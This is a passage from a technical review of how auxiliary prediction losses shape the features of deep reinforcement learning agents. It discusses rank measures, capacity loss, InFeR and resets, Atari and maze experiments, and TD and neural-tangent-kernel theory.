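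An auxiliary loss could also limit overfitting, or keep the network able to learn the new targets that appear as the policy improves. Finally, it could change the data, because an agent that improves slightly earlier visits different states, and training on those states can improve its features. In that case, the better features would partly result from better play.

Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's experiments show how hard it is to separate these routes. They ran A2C on 16 copies of VizDoom, a first-person 3D game, and updated the network after every 128 steps in each copy. When they reduced this to 8 steps, the agent failed on all three tasks. Adding a head that predicted either the current image or a discounted sum of current and future images restored performance and sometimes improved on the original. Shorter sequences also make the batches smaller and noisier, so on one task they used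 256 copies to return the batch to its original size. That alone did not restore performance, so the auxiliary loss must have done more than make up for a small batch.

Individual runs tended either to keep improving or to get stuck early. With 32-step sequences and no auxiliary loss, six out of ten got stuck. An auxiliary loss that kept more runs from getting stuck would raise the average score, even if the successful runs learned the same features as they would without it.

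### What the measurements miss

Researchers usually summarise features with a few numbers. The most common is some form of rank, which counts how many independent directions the features use. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the srank, the smallest k for which

(σ_1 + … + σ_k) / (σ_1 + … + σ_K) ≥ 0.99

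where σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … are the singular values of Φ. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a software library for studying agents that lose the ability to learn, also include a smoother version:

exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

Researchers confusingly call both of these "effective rank". *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) instead divides Φ by the square root of the number of states and counts the singular values above a fixed threshold.

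Suppose the singular values, after this division, are 10, 1 and 0.1. The srank is 2, the smoother version gives 1.42, and counting the values above a threshold of 0.05 gives 3. If all the features shrink a thousandfold, the first two measures do not change but the third falls to 0, so only the third detects features that collapse towards zero.

None of them measures whether the directions are useful. In the earlier example with two independent bits, pairing the constant feature with the reward bit gives the same singular values as pairing it with the irrelevant bit, but only the first pair can express the value function.

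A second measure is the share of dormant units. A unit is dormant if its score, which is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a small threshold τ. Because the score is relative, it also misses a layer that shrinks as a whole. A useful unit can count as dormant too. For example, if τ = 0.025 and the layer's average is 0.5, a unit that equals 1 in the 1% of states near a goal and 0 elsewhere is dormant, because its score is 0.02.

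A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a known quantity from the features of a frozen network. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the agent may not use it. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) probed agents for their position in 3D mazes. In most of the mazes, agents with more accurate probes tended to score higher. But in an I-shaped maze, an agent whose probe was 87.8% accurate scored 203, while one whose probe was only 68.5% accurate scored 252. The opposite arms of this maze are nearly identical, so a good policy may not need the exact position.

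Researchers can also measure how similar a network's features are for different states, but the result depends on which pairs of states they compare. In the maze that Halvagal and colleagues studied, 62% of the pairs that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry also share a best action. A network that groups states by symmetry will therefore seem to group them partly by action too.

### Rank falls under bootstrapped training

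Kumar and colleagues trained DQN only on stored Atari data. After an initial period, the srank dropped, often to between 20 and 100 for 512 features, and scores generally dropped with it. The srank also fell with four times as much data, when the network evaluated a fixed policy, and in a grid world where the network restarted from random weights before each new round of targets. It did not fall when the network learned from Monte Carlo returns, which suggests that bootstrapping causes the drop.

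They explain the fall in rank with a model of several stacked linear layers. Gradient descent on such a network makes large singular values grow faster than small ones. With bootstrapping, the lower-rank network then produces the targets for the next round, so the effect can build up. In the grid world, where they could compute the optimal action values, a linear head became steadily worse at fitting these values as the rank fell, so the features themselves had deteriorated, at least in this case.

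To test whether preventing the fall would help, Kumar and colleagues added the penalty

σ_max² − σ_min²

which pushes the largest and smallest singular values of Φ closer together. They trained on 5% of the stored data. The penalty improved DQN on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and improved CQL, an algorithm designed for stored data, on 11 of the 16. Since the data were fixed, better exploration cannot explain these gains. But the penalty also limits the size of the features, so it changes more than their rank. Results were mixed when agents collected their own data and reused it heavily. The penalty raised the median score of Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, by 20.6%, but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it treats a symptom instead of the root cause.

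### Targets from an untrained network

Lyle and colleagues used a more direct measure of a network's ability to learn. They took networks from different points in training and trained each one on new random targets for a fixed number of steps. If the remaining error is larger for networks from later in training, there has been what they call capacity loss.

They first trained networks on 30 successive sets of random targets for the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting new targets, while networks with about a million parameters became better. Atari agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow became modestly worse at fitting new targets in most games. Their features collapsed mainly in games with rare rewards, most severely with QR-DQN.

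Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds k linear heads g_1, …, g_k to the encoder and saves a copy of the whole network before training starts. The auxiliary loss is

Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ_0))²

where θ are the current weights, θ_0 are the initial ones, and β is a scaling factor. In the main experiments, k was 10 and β was 100. Each head therefore learns to reproduce what it would have output before training, multiplied by 100.

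InFeR improved Rainbow's overall performance on 57 Atari games, mostly through gains in games where Rainbow had been well below human level. It slowed learning in some others, such as Asteroids. The most striking result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where Double DQN, which explores only by taking occasional random actions, never earned any reward without InFeR. With InFeR, Double DQN overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames of training.

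These targets contain no information about rewards or about which states follow one another. At most, like other targets from untrained networks, they contain information about which images look alike. The untrained encoder already has the features needed to produce these targets, so InFeR cannot work by teaching the encoder how the environment behaves.

Two controls narrow down how InFeR works. Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow's final layer the outputs of a separate untrained network as extra features. This did not help, so giving the head more varied features isn't enough. The loss has to act on the earlier layers. They also doubled the width of the last hidden layer in games where InFeR had hurt performance. The harm shrank, disappeared or turned into a benefit, which suggests that the initial features had been taking up capacity that useful ones needed.

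InFeR most plausibly helps by keeping the network able to learn. Random cumulants may work partly for the same reason, since they also raised feature rank and the score in Montezuma's Revenge. However, the Atari results don't rule out changes in the data as a cause of the gains. Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge finds its first reward, it starts to collect different experience, however it found that reward.

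Methods that add no prediction task can also restore an agent's ability to learn. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReDo, which periodically gives dormant units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. The reset barely changes the network's current outputs, so any benefit has to come from later learning. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant units and improved performance.

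Resets may also affect exploration. *DrM* (2023) describes an agent that resets active units as well as dormant ones and adjusts how much it explores based on the share of dormant units. The agent clearly outperformed ReDo in three simulated robot environments, and *DrM* speculates that resetting active units helped it explore.

### Whether rank tracks performance

Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough feature rank is necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it. Their evidence that it is necessary is fairly limited. In games where Rainbow stayed below human level, the agents with low-rank features scored less than half as much as humans. In a sparse-reward version of Pong, one run started to learn only after its rank had recovered.

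*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between feature rank and performance on a larger scale, using the srank and stored data. With one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, agents with a higher rank scored higher on Atari. Across more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features did as well as the best agents from the narrow range, and some with high rank did badly.

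The activation function made a large difference. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, rank and score were strongly correlated. With tanh, a smooth alternative, they mostly were not. The table compares networks above and below the median rank in two games, using normalised scores:

| Game | Difference in score with ReLU | Difference in score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar (rare rewards) | 1.15 | 0.19 |
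| Asterix (frequent rewards) | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Switching from ReLU to tanh also raised the final srank by about 67. Adding the auxiliary objective CURL raised it by only 8, which is about the margin of error. The activation function can therefore affect an agent's srank far more than the auxiliary objective does.

Low rank can also mean different things at different stages of training. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the srank of a ReLU network often fell to a single digit within a handful of updates, without harming performance, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapsed again, along with the score, as many ReLU units stopped responding to any input. A network can therefore have low rank because a very low learning rate has kept it from learning much yet, or because a very high one has made its training break down.

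Falling rank is therefore a useful warning sign in the setting that Kumar and colleagues studied, where a ReLU network trains for a long time on fixed data with bootstrapped targets. In general, rank is a poor measure of the quality of an agent's features, and raising it does not guarantee a higher score.

### When success raises the rank

The correlation can also run in the opposite direction. Nasir and colleagues compared plain PPO with their agent, which predicts a text describing its own state, on 60 sparse-reward tasks with ten runs each. Both agents solved the easy tasks. The text-predicting agent did better on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on about 40% of the hard ones, but neither agent could solve the hardest tasks.

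They saved each network at 40 points during training and measured its rank and dormant units. Rank collapsed in plain PPO but not in the networks trained with text predictions, which also had no dormant units. But Nasir and colleagues note that these measures also improve when a run learns to complete the task. The agent with text predictions succeeded on many of these tasks where plain PPO failed, so its higher rank could result from its success. Comparing the networks before either agent had found a reward would largely avoid this problem.

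Their tests of shorter descriptions are more informative about the cause. On a medium task, an agent that predicted only its goal and current subgoal did much worse than one that predicted its position and last action. Both auxiliary losses gave the encoder a gradient at every step, so a dense gradient alone was not enough. But goals and subgoals change less often than positions, so they may also have provided less to learn from.

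DQN and PPO solved the same maze with different features, which raises another problem for the conventional explanation. To check whether the difference came from how the agents collected data, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but uses only data from its current policy, like PPO. On a smaller maze, its features resembled DQN's, so the learning objective seems to have caused the difference, not the data. The characteristic patterns also appeared before performance peaked, so they were not simply a by-product of mastering the task.

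Here better features do not come with a higher score, but they may still matter later. When Halvagal and colleagues moved trained networks between three Atari games, prior training generally helped DQN more than PPO. They describe this as a correlation, since the two algorithms differ in other ways. They suggest a proper test would be to train PPO with an auxiliary loss that makes its features more like DQN's.

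### Predicting depth instead of receiving it

Auxiliary targets often contain information that the agent does not otherwise receive, and this information alone could explain the gains. Mirowski and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where the distance to every visible surface is available. One agent received these depths as an extra input. Another saw only colour images and learned to predict a coarse 4 × 16 depth map as an auxiliary task. The agent that predicted depth did significantly better, even though it had less information when choosing its actions. Access to depth information therefore cannot explain its advantage, which must come from how the auxiliary loss changed training.

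The form of the target mattered too. Mirowski and colleagues got better results by training the network to classify depth into eight bands than by training it to predict the exact distance with a squared error. The bands contain less information than the exact distance, so this result also points towards easier optimisation as the source of the gains. Some accounts of why cross-entropy helps in value learning are similar.

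The agent that predicted depth did much better than the same agent without auxiliary tasks. In the larger maze with a fixed goal, the area under the learning curve rose from 60 to 158. But the agent without depth prediction also had its rewards clipped, so an apple worth 1 point and a goal worth 10 gave it the same reward. Its training was unstable without clipping. Predicting depth made training stable enough to use the full rewards, so some of the gain probably came from a better reward signal. This is a benefit of the auxiliary loss, but it does not require better final features.

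### What an adequate test would hold fixed

To test the second causal claim, an experiment has to change the features while holding the other routes fixed. Researchers have run several parts of such an experiment, but in different agents and games.

Zheng and colleagues, Veeriah and colleagues, and Voelcker and colleagues blocked the reward's gradient from the encoder. Agents that still perform well show that an auxiliary loss can produce usable features without that gradient. This does not explain the gains in an ordinary agent, where the reward also trains the encoder and might have produced equally good features on its own, more slowly.

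Comparing agents trained on the same data rules out changes in exploration as the cause of a gain. Stored data make this comparison possible, but they don't change as the policy improves. In *tandem* training, which Gulcehre and colleagues also used, two networks with different starting weights learn from the same batches in the same order, but only the first chooses actions, so the data keep changing as its policy improves. If only the second network had the auxiliary loss and it still learned a better policy, the gain could not have come from better data.

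The most direct test is to train one encoder with the auxiliary loss and one without it, on the same data, then freeze both and give each a new head. If the first encoder leads to higher scores, its features are better for that head. Repeating the test without freezing the encoders would show whether one also learns new targets faster. An encoder that leads to higher scores only in this second test has kept its ability to learn but does not have more useful features.

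Farebrother and colleagues tested frozen encoders in two experiments. In *Proto-Value Networks*, the encoders learned from the same stored games, but no frozen encoder was trained on the reward. In their later work on cross-entropy, all the encoders learned from reward, but each used data collected by its own agent. Neither experiment therefore compared reward-trained encoders that had learned from the same data.

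The last part is a set of controls that match the side effects of the auxiliary loss. One control agent would make no auxiliary predictions, but a penalty like Kumar and colleagues' would keep its feature rank equal to that of the agent with the auxiliary loss. If both agents scored the same, the content of the predictions would not matter much. Kumar and colleagues' penalty and InFeR can both raise scores, but neither study tuned its method to match the rank produced by another auxiliary objective.

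A second control would keep the auxiliary loss but replace its targets with ones that ignore what the images look like. Farebrother and colleagues came close to this with targets from hash functions, which led to much worse features than targets from random networks. This is some of the best evidence that the content of the targets matters. Both kinds of target gave the encoder a dense training signal on the same stored games, and the encoders were then frozen, so they could not benefit from being able to keep learning.

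## From simplified models to deep agents

Theorems about auxiliary objectives usually give each state its own row of features, which is why they could not predict how poorly targets from hash functions would work in deep agents. They also rely on other assumptions that deep agents break:

| Assumption | Why the proofs use it | What deep agents do | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate features for each state | the architecture drops out of the equations | share weights across all images | similarities between images help to select the features |
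| equal data from every state | features depend only on P and the cumulants | visit some states far more than others | TD settles on different features |
| symmetric or diagonalisable P | training splits into separate patterns | often make moves they cannot undo | features can rotate for ever or stop improving |
| infinitely many heads | random sums become predictable | use between one and a few thousand | some directions may get no training signal |
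| fixed heads | the equation for Φ becomes linear | train heads and encoder together | simulated features ended up elsewhere |
| heads or predictors that are always optimal | features keep their lengths and angles | train them by gradient descent, with a lag | features can shrink or align |
| infinitely small steps | training follows a differential equation | take finite, noisy steps | features grow longer and can align |
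| fixed policy | P and the true values stay the same | keep improving the policy | features may fit later values poorly |

### Uneven data and asymmetric transitions

Part of Le Lan and colleagues' analysis of TD learning allows for uneven data. With heads that are always up to date, the features can come to rest only if they span an invariant subspace of

ΨGGᵀD

where G holds the cumulants and D each state's share of the data. Equal shares make D a multiple of the identity, so it has no effect. In the two-state example with G = I, a single feature can then rest at (1, 1) or (1, −1). If 90% of the data come from A, the resting points move to (1, 0.52) and (−0.06, 1). As A's share approaches 100%, the first of these approaches (1, 0.47), a multiple of the value function for a reward in A. Le Lan and colleagues' proof that TD moves away from the less important eigenvectors still requires equal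 data.

The transition matrix P can be asymmetric even in very simple environments. In a corridor of three cells, an agent that always moves to a random neighbour goes from either end to the middle with probability 1, but from the middle to a given end with probability only ½. Lyle and Rowland note that the eigenvalues of such a random walk are still real, so much of the theory based on eigenvectors still applies. They also consider matrices without a full set of eigenvectors, for which the error of tabular TD learning approaches a larger subspace that can contain vectors that are not eigenvectors of P.

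Symmetry guarantees only that self-prediction training never lowers the trace objective, not that it finds the leading eigenvectors. Later work sometimes assumes the stronger result, as Song and colleagues do in their proof that centring removes useful information. *PEIRA* (2026) studies which resting points are stable under self-distillation, a family of methods from outside reinforcement learning that includes BYOL. It reports that the stable points combine eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and eigenvectors with the smallest. This agrees with the two-state example in which the agent usually switches states, where both (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.8, attract nearby features.

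### Few heads and finite steps

With fixed heads, a TD step can move a state's features only along combinations of the heads' weight vectors. An encoder with 512 features and 16 fixed heads would therefore have at least 496 directions in which its features never change. The theorem on random cumulants avoids this problem by assuming infinitely many heads. Heads that learn can also reach new directions, since their weights move towards features that help reduce the error.

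Finite steps affect self-prediction in a different way. Suppose the predictor is optimal and one step of size η changes the features from Φ to Φ + ηU. Since ΦᵀU = 0, the new lengths and inner products are

(Φ + ηU)ᵀ(Φ + ηU) = ΦᵀΦ + η²UᵀU

The extra term can only make features longer and cannot reduce their rank, but it can make them more alike. If two orthonormal features both move by the same vector of length 0.1, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.01. If the vector has length 1, the similarity rises to 0.5. This helps explain why higher learning rates led to more alignment in Tang and colleagues' simulations. The calculation leaves out noise from small batches and imperfect predictors, which can also make features shrink.

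### When the heads learn as well

A simulation shows the clearest mismatch between the fixed-head theory and learned heads. If the reward is always zero and many heads stay fixed, the theory predicts that the features shrink towards zero while their span approaches that of the leading eigenvectors of P. In a grid world, these eigenvectors are smooth, meaning they change little from one cell to the next.

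In Lyle and Rowland's four-room grid without reward, a single head left the ten features almost unchanged. The researchers also tried 20 and 200 heads, either keeping them fixed or training them along with the features. They initialized the features as either Gaussian noise or the outputs of an untrained two-layer network.

With 20 or 200 fixed heads, the features became smooth, as predicted. With 20 learned heads, a feature at first resembled the smooth eigenvector with the fifth-largest eigenvalue, but later converged to the least smooth eigenvector, which has the most negative eigenvalue. A value that follows this pattern tends to change sign at every step. Lyle and Rowland saw the same outcome with other learned ensembles that had more heads than features, and left the explanation to future work.

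The equations make this result surprising. With a single feature, any number of learned heads and no reward, the solution is

φ_t = exp(−τ(I − γP)) φ_0

where τ adds up the squared head weights over the course of training, multiplied by the encoder's learning rate. Learning the heads changes how fast and how far the feature moves, but not its path, which still leads towards the smooth eigenvectors. The reversal must therefore come from interactions between several features or from numerical error.

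Numerical error is a plausible explanation because the features in some of these simulations quickly shrank toward zero. Once the features are smaller than the solver's error tolerance, the errors can be larger than the features themselves. Many standard solvers leave the largest errors in the pattern that decays fastest, here the one with the most negative eigenvalue. Repeating the simulation with a much smaller tolerance would test this explanation.

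The features an agent learns depend on how fast its heads learn. Without a reward, fixed heads produce smooth features, while heads that are always optimal have zero weights and leave the features at their initial values. Real agents fall between these extremes, and no theorem describes which features they learn.

### A policy that keeps improving

An agent that improves its policy has to learn a series of value functions, not just the one it would learn for a fixed policy. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that the agent's features should suit the whole series. They define a value-improvement path as a sequence of action-value functions in which no action's value falls and the last function is optimal.

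In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in A, the original policy has the values (6.79, 3.21). Choosing the better action in each state means staying in A and leaving B, which gives the optimal values (10, 9). If the encoder has kept only the original policy's value function as its feature, it can still represent the old values exactly, but its best prediction for the new policy is (11.65, 5.52), which underestimates the value of B by about 3.5.

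The path is usually much smaller than the set of all value functions. For a fixed discount factor, the path's length under policy iteration grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, while the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Covering the path is therefore less ambitious than covering every policy, which was Bellemare and colleagues' aim.

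Dabney and colleagues also give a guarantee. If the features can express every function on the agent's approximate path to within an error of ε, the long-run gap between the agent's policies and the optimal one is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)²

The errors are suitably weighted averages over states and actions. The factor multiplying ε is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 19,800 for γ = 0.99, so the bound is too loose to predict scores.

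An agent cannot train on the value functions of policies it has not yet found, so Dabney and colleagues used past ones. They added one of four auxiliary tasks to Double DQN:

- PastPolicies predicts the values of several earlier policies.
- PastMixtures gives each head a different learning rate and trains all of them towards a target based on their average, so each head blends past value functions differently.
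- CumulantValues predicts the best achievable values for random cumulants.
- CumulantPolicies takes the policies that are best for random cumulants and predicts how much real reward they would earn.

They trained each agent on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs, and saved a checkpoint every 2 million frames. They then froze the features from each checkpoint and measured how well a linear head could fit the agent's value estimates from up to 15 checkpoints earlier or later.

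PastPolicies and PastMixtures performed best, and the agent trained on its value-improvement path had about twice the mean and median scores of plain Double DQN. Methods whose features fitted future values better also tended to score higher. CumulantValues did worse than the other auxiliary tasks overall but did best in some games where exploration is especially hard. PastMixtures also improved Rainbow, even though Rainbow already predicts the distribution of returns.

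This is some of the most direct evidence that useful features and high scores go together, because it tests the features on values the agent has yet to learn. But the evidence is still correlational, and the test differed between agents. Each agent's features had to fit its own later estimates, which is easier when those estimates change slowly.

The success of PastPolicies is also hard to reconcile with the fixed-head theory, in which heads for several policies have much the same effect as heads for their average. Learned heads, nonlinear encoders or action-dependent rewards could each explain the discrepancy.

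Lyle and Rowland's 30-state chain is a more controlled test because all the features had to fit the same sequence of value functions. The singular vectors of Ψ usually fit best, but their fit was worse the further apart the two policies were in the sequence.

The combination that worked best for the next policy was the eigenvectors of P plus the current value function. TD learning produces something similar, because the error in its estimates comes to lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland suggest that this remaining error may help the agent adapt to its next policy. However, the experiment did not train an encoder, so it shows only that such features would be useful if an agent had them.

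Another approach is to learn features that do not depend on a policy. Gao and colleagues point out that the policy determines which data the encoder learns from, and the features in turn affect how the policy improves. On more than 20 control tasks, agents with features learned by factorising the environment's transitions performed about as well as leading methods or better. The prediction target for these features does not depend on the policy, but the training data still does, because the current policy determines which states the agent visits.

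### How an encoder spreads an update

In a network, an update for one state also changes the features of others. A linear encoder is enough to show the effect. Let Φ = OB, where each row of O is the observation for one state and training adjusts the matrix B. With a learning rate of 1, the feature equation for a single head becomes

∂_t Φ = OOᵀδwᵀ

The new factor, OOᵀ, contains the inner product of every pair of observations. If each state has its own one-hot observation, this matrix is the identity, and each state's features again move independently.

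Suppose instead that the agent observes (1, 0) in A and (0.6, 0.8) in B. Then

OOᵀ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]

This matrix multiplies the pattern (1, 1) by 1.6 and the pattern (1, −1) by 0.4. With many fixed heads and no reward, the decay rates in the features change as follows:

| Pattern | One-hot observations | Similar observations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| (1, −1) | 0.28 | 0.11 |

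The shrinking features line up with (1, 1) when the observations are one-hot and with (1, −1) when they are similar, although the transitions and the policy are the same. The similarity between A and B makes it faster to learn what they have in common and slower to learn how they differ.

With random cumulants and these observations, the features would still settle at the same values as before, because OOᵀ is invertible, but they would take a different path there. However, a network that stops training early, or that cannot give every state independent features, may end up with different features. This is one reason a theory based only on P could not have predicted how poorly agents would perform when Voelcker and colleagues scrambled their observations.

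### What kernel theory captures

For a nonlinear network, the neural tangent kernel measures how much an update for one input changes the prediction for another:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇V(x)·∇V(x′)

The gradients are with respect to all the network's weights. With infinitely small steps and equal data, the predictions follow ∂_t V = Θδ, where δ again holds the TD errors. Θ generally changes during training, but under a common way of scaling the weights, it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, because each weight in a wider network has to move less to produce a given change in the output. Theorists call this lazy training.

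St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extend this theory to TD learning with changing batches of data. They consider deterministic environments and keep the targets fixed between updates, as a target network does. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant over a finite training period. While a batch and its targets stay the same, the predictions on that batch follow

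V_t = y + exp(−tΘ)(V_0 − y)

where y holds the targets. The result describes how the network generalises as well as how fast it learns, since the same kernel determines what happens to inputs outside the batch. The order and choice of batches therefore still affect the final predictions. In a deterministic grid world, training with this model was stable and adapted to changes in the data.

However, lazy training leaves out feature learning. A very wide network can change its output by adjusting many hidden units slightly, so its features barely change during training. St-Arnaud and colleagues can therefore predict how values change without describing how an encoder learns new features.

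In the same infinite-width limit, an auxiliary loss can neither help nor harm the main prediction. Suppose the main head has weights w and an auxiliary head has weights u, both drawn independently with variance 1/K for K features. An auxiliary update moves a state's features along u, which changes the main prediction in proportion to u·w. An update from the main loss changes it in proportion to w·w, which is close to 1. The factor u·w is typically about 1/√K in size, or 0.01 for 10,000 features, and it vanishes as K goes to infinity.

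A different scaling allows features to change even in very wide networks. As *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains, mean-field theory divides the output of a network with N hidden units by N instead of √N and adjusts the learning rate to match. The hidden units can then specialise because they change substantially during training. The 2020 convergence result for TD learning in very wide networks uses this approach, but it covers a single value function, not the effect of adding auxiliary heads.

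### Feature learning in a finite network

Li and colleagues drop several of the assumptions at once. Their networks are nonlinear, have finite width, and learn by ordinary gradient steps on small batches. The targets change after every step and use the highest action value at the next stage, as in Q-learning.

Their main multi-step result concerns a task with H stages, two actions and a reward only at the last stage. If the agent acted at random throughout, both actions would have a value of ½ at every earlier stage, so the networks for those stages would have nothing useful to learn. Choosing the best next action changes this. Suppose the next stage's two action values are c + βg and c − βg, where g is a quadratic function of the observation and β is positive. Their maximum is

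c + β|g|

In this task, |g| tends to be larger when g is positive, and the current action affects which values of g are likely at the next stage. The maximum therefore gives the earlier network something to predict. A theory that covers only evaluation of the random policy would leave out this source of features.

Li and colleagues prove that after K updates, every action value is within

exp(−λK/16H) + sampling and width errors

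of the optimal one, apart from a shift that is the same for both actions and so does not affect the agent's choice. The rate λ is roughly proportional to 1/(d + 1), where d is the dimension of the observation. Ignoring logarithms, about Hd updates are enough to make the first term small. If the agent then stops exploring and follows its learned policy, its total shortfall over T episodes grows no faster than d³H^(1/3)T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms.

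The result is still far from a guarantee for an Atari agent. The training data come entirely from random actions, each stage has its own network, and the next observation is almost independent of the current one. The proof also requires a number of episodes that grows roughly as H(d + 1)^10.5. For d = 10, that is about 86 billion times the number of stages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

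The network also has no auxiliary head. If it had one, the auxiliary loss could change the hidden features that the main head uses, which cannot happen under lazy training. Extending the proof to two heads would let researchers calculate when the auxiliary prediction helps the main one.
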